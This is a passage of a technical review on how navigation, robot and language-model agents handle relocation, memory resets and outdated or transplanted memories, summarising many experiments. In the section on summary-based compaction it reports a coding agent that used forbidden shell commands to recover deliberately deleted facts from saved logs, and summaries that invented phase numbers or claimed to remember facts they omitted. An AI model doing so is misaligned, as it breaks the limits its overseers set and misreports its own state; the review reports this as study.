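| StratXplore | 76, 65 | −4, −6 | +3, +2 | −2, −3 | −13, −17 |

At the hardest destination, the recurrent agent lost 30 of its 63 points, or nearly half its successes, while the StratXplore agent lost 13 of its 76, or about a sixth. The five agents rank in the same order whether we measure the loss in points or as a proportion, so their different starting levels don't explain the ranking. The experimenters gave no distances, so it is unclear why a random place "close" to the route was so much harder than one within three steps of the agent's path.

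The moves onto the correct route are the most informative. The three map-based agents did slightly better after them, which suggests that the new places were no worse than the old ones, yet the recurrent and hierarchical agents lost 6 and 7 points. Stale memory could explain these losses. An agent following directions has to keep a record of how many it has already carried out. If it is moved forward along the route, that record falls behind, and the agent may look for a dining table that it will never pass. The experimenters suggested that moved agents keep repeating their earlier actions, but reported no measurements of this. They also gave no number of episodes or margins of error, so gains of 1 to 3 points could be due to chance.

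### Why the ranking is hard to interpret

The StratXplore agent's inputs include its position and heading at every step. If these were correct after the move, the agent had its new location and its map stayed accurate, so its situation was much easier than a kidnapped robot's. The description does not explain what the other four agents received after a move.

The written directions also stop fitting once the agent is moved, because they describe a route from the original starting point. An agent that started at the new location with an empty memory would have the same problem, and so would a reactive policy. The experiment included no reactive policy and no fresh starts from the places agents were moved to. Without those fresh starts, we can't tell how much of the 30-point loss came from the recurrent memory and how much from a bad location or unsuitable directions.

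The StratXplore agent may also have had relevant practice. Its developers trained it to label each part of a path as on the route, off the route or returning to it. They made the training paths by adding detours, some of which ended at places the path had already passed or at random places nearby. Two of the four kidnapping destinations closely resemble these endpoints, so the agent's lead over the topological-metric agent might come from this training rather than the extra memory. The StratXplore agent learned by imitation, not from rewards, using recorded expert demonstrations and then a teacher that suggested the next action. The study does not report how the other four agents learned. Its results are therefore evidence about memory designs in general rather than about reinforcement learning.

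The baselines are also inconsistent. The other four agents' undisturbed scores match their published results on the validation buildings, but the StratXplore agent's 76% matches its result on a separate set of test buildings. It scored 77.6% on the validation buildings. If all the kidnapping runs used the validation buildings, each of the StratXplore agent's losses should be nearly 2 points larger, and its lead over the topological-metric agent at the hardest destination would shrink from 5 points to between 3 and 4. An independent repetition would be valuable because StratXplore's developers ran the comparison themselves.

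### A move that agents had practised

An older experiment, reported by Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, did include a reactive policy. It used a simplified version of the Morris water maze, a standard memory test for rodents. The agent moves around a circular tank and receives a reward for being on a hidden platform, which it can detect only when it gets there. After the agent has spent five steps on the platform, the environment moves it to a random position but leaves the platform where it is. Each episode lasts 200 steps, so the agent can earn more reward by returning quickly.

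Two recurrent agents, trained with different algorithms, found the platform much faster on their second and third attempts than on their first. The reactive agent learned a limited way of searching but could not use what it had found, so it had to search again each time it was moved.

This is close to a fresh-start comparison, because the agent begins every attempt at a random place, with an empty memory on the first attempt and a memory of the platform on later ones. The recurrent agents were faster after being moved than from a fresh start, so the memory part of their loss was negative. The reactive agent lost nothing to stale memory but still performed worse after the move, contrary to the common claim that it should be the one to recover.

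Memory helped partly because the most useful thing the agent remembered, the platform's location, was still correct after the move. Only the agent's own position had changed, and it presumably received a new reading of that, since it would otherwise have had trouble steering towards the remembered location. If the experimenters had moved the platform instead, the same memory would have led the agent to the wrong place.

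The moves were also part of training. An agent that assumed it was still near the platform would have been wrong after every reset, and training would have discouraged that assumption. The agents could therefore learn to remember the platform's location while updating their estimate of their own. The door-counting robot in the corridor had no such practice. If somebody had often moved it during training, relying on its count would have reduced its reward, and it might have learned to use another cue.

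A relocation can also be announced. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a navigation system that keeps its memory of a house from one task to the next. After a planned relocation between tasks, the system starts the next task with views of its new surroundings and uses its memory to work out where it is. This resembles the wake-up problem in robotics.

No published study appears to have moved reactive and memory-based agents without warning under the same conditions. Lan and colleagues put agents into unfamiliar states in their relay experiments, but did not compare agents with and without memory.

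### Turning a robot away from its target

*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested how three published models respond to smaller displacements without warning. Each model steers a simulated robot to follow a described target through a building, using text, the current camera image and some past images. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran them on 2,102 episodes without retraining them.

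In one test, a disturbance turned the robot's body until the target was up to 30 degrees outside its field of view. The turn happened either between two camera images or over several. The table shows how much each model's success rate fell after the largest turn, as a share of its success rate without the disturbance. It counts only episodes in which the disturbance occurred.

| Model | Undisturbed success, all episodes | Share lost, abrupt turn | Share lost, gradual turn |
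|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 61.6% | 81% | 69% |
| LightNav-0 | 91.5% | 91% | 44% |
| OmTrackVLA | 78.0% | 95% | 90% |

After an abrupt turn, the current image no longer shows the target, so a reactive policy could only search for it. A model that also has past images can, in principle, infer which way the robot turned. If the whole scene has shifted to the left between two images, the robot has turned to the right and should turn back. The earlier image is therefore still useful, even though it no longer matches what the robot sees.

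Zlotnikov and colleagues tested whether the models used this evidence. The researchers could read the direction of a large turn from each model's internal state or, for OmTrackVLA, from its planned turn. They then replaced the part of the state that encoded the direction with the same part from a run in which the robot had turned the other way. If the models relied on this information, their next movement should have reversed. The swap changed the movement by only a few per cent as much as reversing the entire disturbance did. After abrupt turns, the models turned back in the right direction barely more often than chance.

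The robots were physically able to recover. When a simple controller took over and turned the robot back, it was more likely to find the target within 20 steps if it was given the true direction of the disturbance than if it guessed. This held for every model in all three sets of buildings. After abrupt turns, the controller also restored most of the lost success for LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA and about half for Uni-NaVid. These models failed mainly because they made too little use of correct information, which is a different problem from relying on outdated information.

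LightNav-0's loss after a gradual turn was much smaller because it kept the target in view during the turn more often than the other two models did, probably by turning back against the disturbance while it could still see the target. This suggests that an agent that depends on the current image may handle a slow displacement well but fail when the same displacement happens all at once.

### Separating the new position from the altered memory

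Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, came closer to separating the effects of a move. They used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent policy that flies a simulated drone through a 20-by-20-metre area with ten other aircraft. Another controller sometimes steers the drone for one or two seconds, then hands control back. At the drone's speed, a two-second override can move it at most 3 metres. The network keeps receiving observations during the override, so the move is not hidden from it. Training also included overrides, and by the later stages they occurred in half of all episodes.

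Conrad and colleagues paired every flight that had an override with one that had none, using the same starting conditions and random seed. When a two-second override kept the drone flying straight, the drone failed in 23% of pairs where the undisturbed drone succeeded. When a controller steered it away from the goal and towards other aircraft, it failed in 30%. These figures overstate the net harm because they leave out pairs in which the override turned a failure into a success. In dense traffic, even a small change of course could cause a failure or prevent one.

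A third set of flights tested the altered memory on its own. The drone followed the undisturbed path but received the memory from the interrupted flight at the moment of handback, so its position and current observation were the same as in an undisturbed flight. The collision rate rose by 4.6%, which suggests that the memory caused some of the harm by itself, though the new position also mattered.

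However, emptying the memory at handback led to more collisions than leaving it alone. The drone receives the direction and distance to its destination for only five steps at a time, followed by 40 steps without them, and it observes at most three of the other aircraft at once. Emptying the memory erases what the drone has stored about its destination and the other aircraft. The altered memory was worse than an accurate one but better than none, so a relocation detector that cleared this drone's memory would have made it less safe.

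The altered memory also lasted longer in flight than on recorded data. When Conrad and colleagues gave the interrupted and undisturbed networks identical observations, the difference between their memories kept shrinking. It shrank much less in real flights because the two drones were in different places and chose different actions, so they kept observing different things. The guard robot that walked into the wrong wing had the same problem.

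Conrad and colleagues also trained a reactive policy on this task, but it reached only about 10% success with three other aircraft and never progressed to the full ten. They did not test it with overrides. Practice was enough to make being moved harmless in the water maze, but it was therefore not enough for the drone. The drone has to keep track of its destination and several moving aircraft while another controller changes its course, whereas a water-maze agent needs to remember only one fact that stays true.

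### Using a recorded route from a different starting point

A memory of a whole route may be accurate but hard to use from another location. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemTransfer*, tested this with 100 navigation tasks in a simulated warehouse. They gave the agent records of earlier expert runs and then had it start somewhere else, but they did not move it during a task.

The agent is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and chooses a movement. The model stays the same throughout, and only its memory differs. Every version has the last six steps of the current run, and one version has nothing else. The others add one of the following:

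- the whole recorded route, with its actions and selected images ("full-context");
- a short segment of a recorded route, chosen because its first image resembles the current view ("episodic");
- a written summary of where objects, landmarks and passages are;
- general written advice about navigating the warehouse ("semantic").

| Memory | Original start, one recording | New start, one recording | New start, four recordings | Same, with a route blocked |
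|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last six steps only | 15% | 22% | 22% | 10% |
| Full-context | 95% | 47% | 48% | 28% |
| Episodic | 100% | 52% | 66% | 37% |
| Written summary | 43% | 44% | 44% | 17% |
| General advice | 15% | 20% | 17% | 4% |

(The recordings are per task. The version with only the last six steps uses none. A sixth version, which combined the summary and the advice, did no better than the summary alone.)

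With one recording, the two memories that store routes lost about 48 points of success rate when the start changed, while the written summary lost nothing. Both route memories still succeeded slightly more often than the summary at the new start, so the smaller drop did not mean a higher success rate. They also succeeded more than twice as often as the baseline agent, which had no recordings. One recorded route added 24 or 29 points to that agent's success rate, depending on the memory, so storing routes remained a clear net benefit even though it had lost much of its value.

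The size of the displacement also mattered. In another comparison, Tang and colleagues kept the agent's start fixed and changed where the recorded route began. When the recording began 2 to 4 metres away in the same aisle, the agent succeeded 78% of the time with full-context memory and 90% with episodic memory. When it began at least 6 metres away in another aisle, with the robot facing a different direction, success fell to 34% and 43%, respectively. With the written summary, success was 47% at the shorter distance and 46% at the longer one, where it was higher than with full-context memory.

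A recorded route is valuable because it gives the agent its next action. At the original start, the episodic version succeeded every time when it received the recorded actions along with the images, but only 49% of the time with images alone. Those actions are useful only if the agent is in the right place to follow them. The agent in this test always knows its exact position and heading, but it has to work out where to join the route.

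Episodic memory deals with part of this problem by choosing a segment that matches the current view. It therefore benefited from four recordings, because one was more likely to pass near the agent. The full-context version gained almost nothing from the extra recordings. Robots that place new particles according to their latest sensor reading use a similar approach, and both methods work less well where different places look alike.

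Some tasks required the agent to return to its own starting point. Even with four recordings, the agent using episodic memory succeeded on only 22% of these tasks from a new start, compared with 93% of tasks that required it to return to an object it had already visited. The recordings lead back to the object but not to the new starting point, which the agent has to remember itself.

The agent with the summary coped best with a new start, because moving the agent does not change where the objects are. It did badly when a passage was blocked, because this made some of the summary's route information wrong. It tried to enter a blocked cell in 80% of runs, compared with 65% for the agent with no recordings. Of the runs in which it tried, it completed the task in only 15%, compared with about 30% for the agents with route memories.

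### When objects move instead of the agent

In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can replace information that has become wrong. In one task, Color-Cubes, an agent moves around a grid to reach a cube of a given colour. The task doesn't relocate the agent, but cubes other than the target may jump to new cells. The agent can always find out its own position, but its memory of the cubes' positions may be outdated.

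The researchers compared a policy without memory with four memory designs: a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with several gates; a transformer; Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), whose stored traces fade over time; and Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM), which adjusts how strongly it keeps each part of its memory. With only one cube, there was nothing to update, and the transformer, FFM and SHM succeeded every time. The LSTM succeeded 52% of the time, and the policy without memory never succeeded.

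Every agent scored zero with three cubes, a 30% chance of a jump at each step and three targets to reach in turn, so this result cannot rank the designs. It may also have little to do with stale memory. As Shchendrigin and colleagues describe the easier of the two three-cube levels, the agent sees the new positions and colours of all the cubes immediately after every jump, and the cube it is looking for stays put until the agent reaches it. In the harder level, the agent sees the new positions but has to work out which cube moved.

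The designs do perform differently on their other task, Endless T-Maze. At the start of each corridor, the agent receives a signal telling it whether to turn left or right at the end, and this replaces any earlier signal. A single corridor tests only whether the agent can remember a signal, while several corridors also test whether it can replace one. The table gives success rates for corridors of varying lengths up to ten steps, averaged over ten training runs.

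| Policy | One corridor | Three corridors | Ten corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| FFM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SHM | 91% | 6% | 0% |
| Transformer | 57% | 16% | 1% |
| No memory | 24% | 0% | 0% |

FFM and SHM could remember one signal but could not get through three corridors. The transformer's failure is less informative, because its 57% on a single left-or-right choice is barely better than guessing, so it may never have learned to remember the signal. Guessing at three junctions would succeed 12.5% of the time. FFM and SHM did worse than that, so acting on the wrong signal cannot be their only problem. They may also have turned too early or failed to turn.

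When every corridor was five steps long, FFM succeeded every time, even with ten corridors. A memory that fades at set rates can suit a task in which information always becomes outdated after the same interval. A relocation can happen at any time, so the test with corridors of varying length is the closer comparison.

Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its gates, which learn when to discard stored information. To test this, they replaced the LSTM with a GRU, which has fewer gates, and with a plain recurrent network, which has none. These comparisons used fixed-length corridors and tested the agents on different numbers and lengths of corridor than in training. The plain network succeeded in only a few conditions, the GRU in more, and the LSTM in the most.

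In this task, however, a new signal always marks the moment when the old one becomes wrong, and the agents encountered this in every training episode with more than one corridor. The LSTM learned to respond to the new signal. An agent moved without warning gets no such signal and has to detect from ordinary observations that its memory is out of date.

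## What happens when trained agents lose their memory or receive the wrong one?

An experimenter can leave an agent where it is and change only its memory, by emptying it or replacing it with the memory from a different run. Emptying the memory reduced the air-hockey robot's saves by nearly half and made the drone collide more often after an override. Neither agent regained the missing information in time to use it. Other agents' performance drops much less because they observe the missing information again as they continue the task.

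### A hundred steps without memory

In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one controller for many simulated robots with different bodies. They trained it on 100 bodies with up to 12 limbs each and tested it on 70 others. At every step, the controller receives each limb's position and speed, along with fixed properties such as mass. These inputs omit some important properties, such as how strongly moving one limb affects the rest of the body. The controller can infer these only from how the body responds, so it keeps a small recurrent memory for each limb.

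To find out how much the controller used this memory, Engwegen and colleagues held all the hidden states at zero for the first 100 steps of each episode and then let them update normally. The robots moved poorly while the states were held at zero, but their reward per step then climbed back to the level of ordinary runs. Engwegen and colleagues plot this recovery but don't state how long it took.

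The controller could recover because every movement provides new information about how the body responds, so it could regain everything the memory would have held. It could not regain the reward it missed in the first 100 steps, but an episode can last 1,000 steps.

This was a mild kind of memory loss because the hidden state starts every episode at zero anyway. The experiment delayed the memory instead of erasing what it had already stored. When the memory started working at step 100, it started from zero, as it had in every training episode, although the robot's body may have been in an unusual position by then.

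The poor movement in the first 100 steps also doesn't show how well a robot can walk without memory, because a network that learned to use a memory and then lost it may behave differently from a reactive policy trained without one. Engwegen and colleagues trained other controllers that never had a memory, and these could move many of the same robots, though they did worse on unfamiliar bodies.

### Rebuilding a memory from recent observations

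Missing memory is also a problem when training recurrent networks. Many reinforcement-learning methods store an agent's experience and later train the network on short stretches of it. A stretch from the middle of an episode lacks the observations that came before it, so the network needs a hidden state to start from. It could start from zeros, but a network in mid-episode would rarely be in that state. Experimenters could instead save the hidden state the network had at the time, but training will have changed the network's weights by the time they use it, and the saved state may have a different effect under the new weights.

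In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied what they call recurrent state staleness, in which a network uses a saved memory state that an earlier version of the network produced. Unlike a relocated agent's memory, this state describes the right situation.

The usual remedy is called burn-in. The network runs through the opening steps of the stretch only to update its hidden state, then learns from the rest. R2D2, the agent Kapturowski and colleagues built, quadrupled the previous best result on a standard set of 57 Atari games, though that gain came from the whole training system and not from burn-in alone. Engwegen and colleagues used the same method for their robots, with stretches of 80 steps and a burn-in of 20, and started each stretch from the saved hidden state.

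Burn-in corrects a memory only as far as recent observations can replace older ones. For the running average described earlier, 12% of a starting error remains after 20 observations when $a = 0.9$, and 82% remains when $a = 0.99$. A fact the agent last observed 500 steps ago is not in those 20 observations. The saved hidden state may still contain it, so there is good reason to start from that state even if part of it has become unreadable.

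Starting each training stretch with the network's memory set to zeros gives it practice at resuming a task midway with an empty memory, as it would have to after a memory reset. The network also gets less practice at using what it observed before the stretch began, so it may come to rely less on old information.

### How much of the past an agent uses

The number of recent steps an agent needs to rebuild a useful memory depends on the task. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* for an agent navigating a house without vision. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning and used an LSTM for its memory. The agent's only inputs are the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it has 2,000 steps to stop within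 20 centimetres of the goal.

In houses it had never been in, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time, with an SPL of 62.9%. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits had an SPL of 46%, even when it was given the direction to turn at each wall.

Wijmans and colleagues limited how far back the agent could remember by rebuilding its hidden state before every action. They started from zeros and ran the network over only the last $k$ observations, as in a burn-in of $k$ steps. With $k = 1$, the agent almost never reached the goal. Success rose with $k$ and levelled off at about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

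An agent without memory fails here because it cannot tell that it has hit a wall. The only sign of a collision is that the agent's position stays the same after a forward move, so the agent has to compare its positions before and after the move. It also has to remember where the walls were to avoid hitting them again.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the beginning, to test whether the short memories did badly only because the network had trained with a long one. The longest limit they could manage, 256 steps, still fell short of an unlimited memory.

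These figures give a rough idea of how a memory reset would affect the blind agent, although nobody tested a single reset in the middle of a run. Two hundred steps after a reset, its hidden state would be the same as with $k = 200$. It would need about 1,000 steps, half the time allowed for the task, to regain its full memory. A single reset should do less harm than a permanent limit of 200 steps, because the memory would keep growing. The agent would still know its position and the goal's, since it receives both at every step, but it would have to bump into the walls again to relearn where they are.

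### What the memory holds, and whether another agent can use it

Wijmans and colleagues trained separate networks to predict facts about the run from the blind agent's hidden state, which serves as its memory. A simple classifier predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96% accuracy.

Another network drew a floor plan from the agent's memory, covering places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Each plan's score was the area marked on both it and the true plan, divided by the area marked on either one. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from a network with random weights that was moved along the same path. The plans often included a wall that the agent had never touched. If the agent had followed one wall, for example, the drawing network tended to add a second one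 parallel to it, as in a corridor. Some of this must come from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general.

The memory was selective. A third kind of network, used to recover the agent's past positions from that memory, was less accurate for detours in which the agent had looped back. An agent that forgets its detours has less to store, but it could repeat one.

The same group also transplanted memory from one agent to another. After the first agent reached its goal, they gave its final hidden state to a second agent, which set out from the original starting point towards the same goal. The second agent avoided many of the first agent's detours and achieved an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It did equally well when travelling from the goal back to the start.

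Part of this improvement did not come from the transplant. Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent separately, and a version of it that began with an empty memory already outperformed the first agent. The transplanted memory added about 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success rate over that version. A memory from the random network was no better than an empty one.

The transplanted memory resembles that of an agent moved from the goal to the start. It ends at a different location from the second agent's, but the walls recorded in it are still in the same places. The second agent could use it because it received its true position at every step and had practised with transplanted memories throughout training. The maze agents of Li and colleagues got a similar head start from another agent's memory, so a transplant can help when both runs are in the same surroundings.

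Sighted agents may store less in memory than blind ones. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence that floor plans could be recovered from the memory of agents with a depth camera, and suggest that such agents can often use simpler strategies. If so, a memory reset would harm a sighted agent less, because it can look at the walls again.

### The history of a different run

Transplanting a memory from one run into another can do great damage when the runs differ in the one fact the task depends on. Zhang and colleagues tested this during ordinary simulated runs in which a robot has to return a block to the tray it came from. They used two published robot policies, Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++, without further training. They do not report how the policies originally learned. Robot policies of this type usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the results may not carry over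 to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

At a fixed event in each run, the agent's stored history was replaced while everything else, including the camera image, stayed the same. Some runs received a reconstruction of their own history, to check whether the replacement itself did any harm. Others received the history of a run in which the block had come from a different tray. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

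| History after the replacement | Mem-0 | BridgeVLA++ |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own, rebuilt | 47 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| From a run with the opposite target | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the wrong history, the robot went to the other run's tray in all 96 cases. In the only failure with a rebuilt history, the robot chose the right tray but did not complete the movement. The 48 runs per policy are not fully independent, since they come from 24 pairs of histories for BridgeVLA++ and 12 for Mem-0, but the difference is too large for the exact number of independent runs to matter.

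In separate runs, Zhang and colleagues emptied Mem-0's memory instead. It succeeded in 5 of 24 runs when they did this early and in 6 of 24 when they did it later, as the robot grasped the block to return it. This is about the success rate a robot would achieve by picking one of the task's four possible targets at random, whereas a wrong memory left it with no chance of success.

The harm from a wrong memory can take a while to show. When the memory was replaced early, the robot's next movements did not point clearly to either tray, but in every run it eventually went to the tray in the replacement memory. When the memory was replaced later, the next movements already pointed to that tray in 21 of 24 runs. Someone who watched only the first few movements after an early replacement might conclude that the memory does not affect the policy.

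A policy can also respond to its memory without using it well. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of histories that lead to the same present, and changing the history changed Mem-0's movements in all 64 pairs. Mem-0 chose the right tray 73% of the time, but it chose correctly for both histories on all three repetitions in only 20 pairs. Most of the errors involved one tray, for which it was right 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% for each of the others.

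In another task, Swap, the robot has to exchange two identical blocks between three trays. Changing the history altered the robot's movement in all 24 pairs, but the robot headed for the same tray with both histories, so it was right in exactly half the cases. Giving it the wrong memory at that moment would do no harm, because the correct memory wasn't helping it choose the right tray.

Results on real hardware are weaker still. Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 for a pair of robot arms and ran the block-returning task 32 times. The robot chose the right tray 6 times and a wrong one 6 times, and in most of the other runs it made no clear choice. Swapping its memory changed the planned joint angles by about 0.008 radians, less than the 0.067 radians by which they varied randomly between repetitions. So far, only two policies in simulation have shown the clear split between 48 successes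 and none.

### Giving the lost information back

If a memory reset causes a failure only because information is missing, restoring that information should prevent it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Mem-0 on the Swap task. In the first experiment, they emptied the memory in 24 runs and rebuilt it from the full record of observations before the policy's next decision. Emptying the memory had reduced the number of successes by 12, and rebuilding it recovered all of them.

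The second experiment restored the memory only after the robot had worked without it for 30 or 90 commands. It also tested whether a small part of the memory would be enough. Mem-0 stores its 30 most recent observations and one other item, the anchor, which takes 4,096 bytes, or about 3% of the record.

| Treatment | Successful runs out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No fault | 26 |
| Fault, nothing restored | 6 |
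| Fault, anchor restored | 20 |
| Fault, whole memory restored | 20 |

Restoring the anchor worked as well as restoring everything. By the time the experimenters intervened, the robot had refilled its list of recent observations with new ones, so the anchor was the only part of its memory that still differed. The gain over restoring nothing was 39 percentage points (95% interval 28 to 50).

The runs without restoration also show how an empty memory can turn into a wrong one. After the fault, Mem-0 created a new anchor from whatever it observed next. That anchor described the scene halfway through the task and replaced one from before the fault.

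Neither kind of restoration brought success back to 26. Since the memory was complete again, the remaining failures probably come from what the robot did in the meantime. A robot that has put a block on the wrong tray still has to deal with that after its memory is restored. Rebuilding the memory before the next decision had recovered every lost success, which fits this explanation.

### Facts that the agent can observe again

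The multi-limbed robots regained their normal reward without help, but the robot that had forgotten which tray the block came from did not. The multi-limbed robots' memories held information about how their bodies respond, which a robot can find out again by moving. The other robot had no way to find out where the block came from once both trays were empty.

We can put a limit on how well any agent could do after a memory reset. Let $F$ be the lost fact and $O$ everything that the agent can still observe before it has to act on that fact. Even an agent that makes perfect use of its observations chooses correctly with a probability of at most

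$$P(\text{correct}) \le \sum_{o} \max_{f} P(F = f,\; O = o).$$

The agent does best by picking the most likely value of the lost fact $F$ given its observation $O$. If $O$ always reveals $F$, the limit on its success rate is 1. If $O$ contains no information about $F$, the limit is the probability of the best guess, which is 1/4 for four equally likely trays. Suppose the block leaves a visible mark on its original tray half the time. The agent then chooses correctly in those cases and guesses in the rest, so the limit is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25$, or 62.5%.

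Besides the agent's sensors, the limit depends on its actions, which determine what it observes, and on how much time is left. The blind agent can find the walls again, but it has to collide with each one, which uses up some of its remaining steps. The air-hockey robot could observe the puck again once tracking returned, but by then the shot might have been in the goal.

The same distinction applies to wrong memories. New observations can overwrite an error if they keep supplying the correct fact, but otherwise the error stays.

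With four equally likely trays, an agent that always trusts its memory does better than one that always empties it and guesses, as long as the memory is wrong less than three-quarters of the time. If $q$ is the probability that the memory is wrong, trusting it succeeds with probability $1 - q$, and guessing succeeds with probability 1/4. In Zhang and colleagues' test, $q$ was 1 because the experimenters deliberately chose a wrong history, so the tray results do not show that an agent should empty its memory whenever it could be wrong.

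### Agents that keep written notes

When an agent's memory is text, an experimenter can remove a single fact and leave the rest unchanged. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is this machine playing?* with agents they call Eko. Each agent is a language model that runs through an ordinary coding assistant and controls a body on a simulated island. It reads the positions of objects as text and sends commands such as "jump", "place" and "throw".

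Thirteen of these agents spent 30 hours each on the island without an assigned task. Every hour, the experimenters cleared the agent's current conversation and put all the objects back in their original places. Only the agent's files survived, including a log of events and notes on what it had learned. Each agent therefore went through a memory reset and a return to the start 29 times. The model's weights did not change, so there was no reinforcement learning during the study. Cloos and colleagues do not describe how the developer trained the model.

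They then gave the agents four goals, with one hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents whose notes were blank. On average, the experienced agents got 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, and the new ones got 3.5. When the goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 new ones.

The island starts with only 12 blocks, enough for two towers. To build a third, an agent has to know that a rock produces new blocks when it lands hard enough. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this from one agent's notes and ran it five times on each goal. The average number of towers it built fell from six to two, and its scores on the other three goals did not change.

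The agent could observe the lost fact again by throwing the rock hard. Nearly all the agents had discovered this at some point in their 30 hours. But they had little reason to try it during an hour of building towers, and only two of the new agents got past two towers. An agent can fail to recover a fact that it could observe again, because it does not know there is something to look for.

Removing a different piece of knowledge had mixed results. Another agent had correctly noted that blocks fly higher if it jumps before throwing them. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point from below. But when the goal was to get as many objects up there as possible, it moved more without the note, probably because it stopped overusing jump-throws and went back to carrying objects up and placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

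Cloos and colleagues also compared a wrong memory with an empty one. One agent had wrongly recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably with the "place" command and should throw them into position. When the researchers erased this belief without replacing it, the agent built significantly taller towers. In the original comparison, two experienced agents had built towers only four blocks high, lower than the worst result from any new agent.

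As with the guard robot, this kind of false belief can persist because an agent that believes placing doesn't work may never try it again. One agent had recorded that the rock could not be placed at all, but it later went against its own notes and tried again from a greater height. It succeeded and went on to use the rock as a step.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

Language-model agents on long tasks also lose information without anyone erasing it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the software running the agent replaces it with a summary that the model writes, and the agent continues from there. This process, called compaction, partially resets the agent's memory, with the agent choosing what to keep.

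Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, measured how repeated compaction affects facts that an agent has read only once. The agent was a commercial coding assistant running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, with no further training by Saha. It first read ten invented facts, such as a deadline for undoing a software release. Saha then deleted the file containing them so the agent could not reread it. Next, the agent checked 64 source files in 16 phases, which produced enough text to force compaction more than a hundred times. Finally, it had to include the ten facts in its report.

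In one run, the agent had no memory beyond the conversation and its summaries. In the other, an external store held the ten facts, and software reinserted them into the conversation after every compaction.

| | No store | External store |
|---|---|---|
| Compactions | 108 | 138 |
| Summaries containing all ten facts | 2 | 53 |
| Summaries containing none | 106 | 85 |
| Compactions after which software supplied all ten facts | 0 | 138 |

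Without the store, the facts disappeared at the first compaction. They came back once, when a search the agent ran for another purpose printed them. The next two summaries included them, and the one after that omitted them. Every summary in both runs contained either all of the facts or none of them.

The store made up for this by delivering the ten facts to the agent after all 138 compactions, using about 240 tokens (word fragments) each time. The summaries remained unreliable. The last 72 all left out the facts, even though they were in the text the model was summarizing.

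The ten facts had nothing to do with checking source files, so a sensible summary might well leave them out. Saha also counted a fact as present only if its exact wording survived. A single summary usually kept what the work required. In a separate set of 12 programming runs with a larger model, every run went through at least one compaction and finished the task correctly.

Both agents wrote all ten facts into the final report, but Saha marks the result of the agent without the store as invalid. Although Saha had deleted the original file to make the facts impossible to observe again, near the end this agent searched the log files that the coding assistant had saved on the disk, found the old conversation and copied the facts from it. It searched with shell commands, which it had been told not to use. The prompt for every phase repeated this rule, so forgetting cannot explain why the agent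 broke it.

Saha had not put the list of phases and files in the store, so the second agent lost track of it over 138 compactions. It skipped two phases and then invented its own numbering, which at one point reached "Phase 52: Files 203–206". It went over finished files again under this numbering and searched for a task description that had never existed. It found 70% of the items it was supposed to list, while the agent without a store found 93%. This is not a fair test of the store, because the second agent had to read the files in smaller pieces and each setup was run only once.

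The invented phases, like Mem-0's new anchor, show wrong information replacing missing information. When the agent no longer knew which phase it was in, it guessed, and the next summary recorded the guess as fact. Each later summary repeated it. In an earlier trial run, a summary included the claim that the agent still remembered all ten facts, but none of the facts themselves.

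## Can agents be trained or designed to recover?

In most of the memory experiments, someone outside the agent knew that its memory had failed and could choose when to repair it. An agent working alone has no such help, but its developers can make it practise being moved or losing its memory, give it a memory that holds less or fades, add a way to detect the failure, or keep information somewhere the failure cannot affect.

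### Practising the disturbance

The most direct remedy is to cause the disturbance during training. The loop below does this for a policy with memory, where `phi` is the memory's update rule.

```
for each training episode:
    put the agent at a random start
    memory = empty
    for each step:
        with probability p_move:
            put the agent at a random place    # memory stays as it is
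        with probability p_reset:
            memory = empty                     # agent and world stay as they are
        observation = what the agent now observes
        memory = phi(memory, observation, last action)
        action = policy's choice, given observation and memory
        carry out the action and record the reward
    adjust the policy and phi to earn more reward
```

Ordinary training moves the agent and empties its memory at the start of every episode, thousands of times in all. But because both happen at once, the agent never carries outdated memories into a new position. The door-counting robot in the 20-cell corridor shows which situations an agent can practise with each kind of event.

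| Training event | Robot's count and position afterwards | What it can practise |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start | count 0, cell 1 | The normal task |
| Random start | count 0, cell 12 | Coping without a memory |
| Memory reset at cell 12 | count 0, cell 12 | Coping without a memory |
| Relocation from cell 12 to cell 2 | count 2, cell 2 | Coping with a stale memory |

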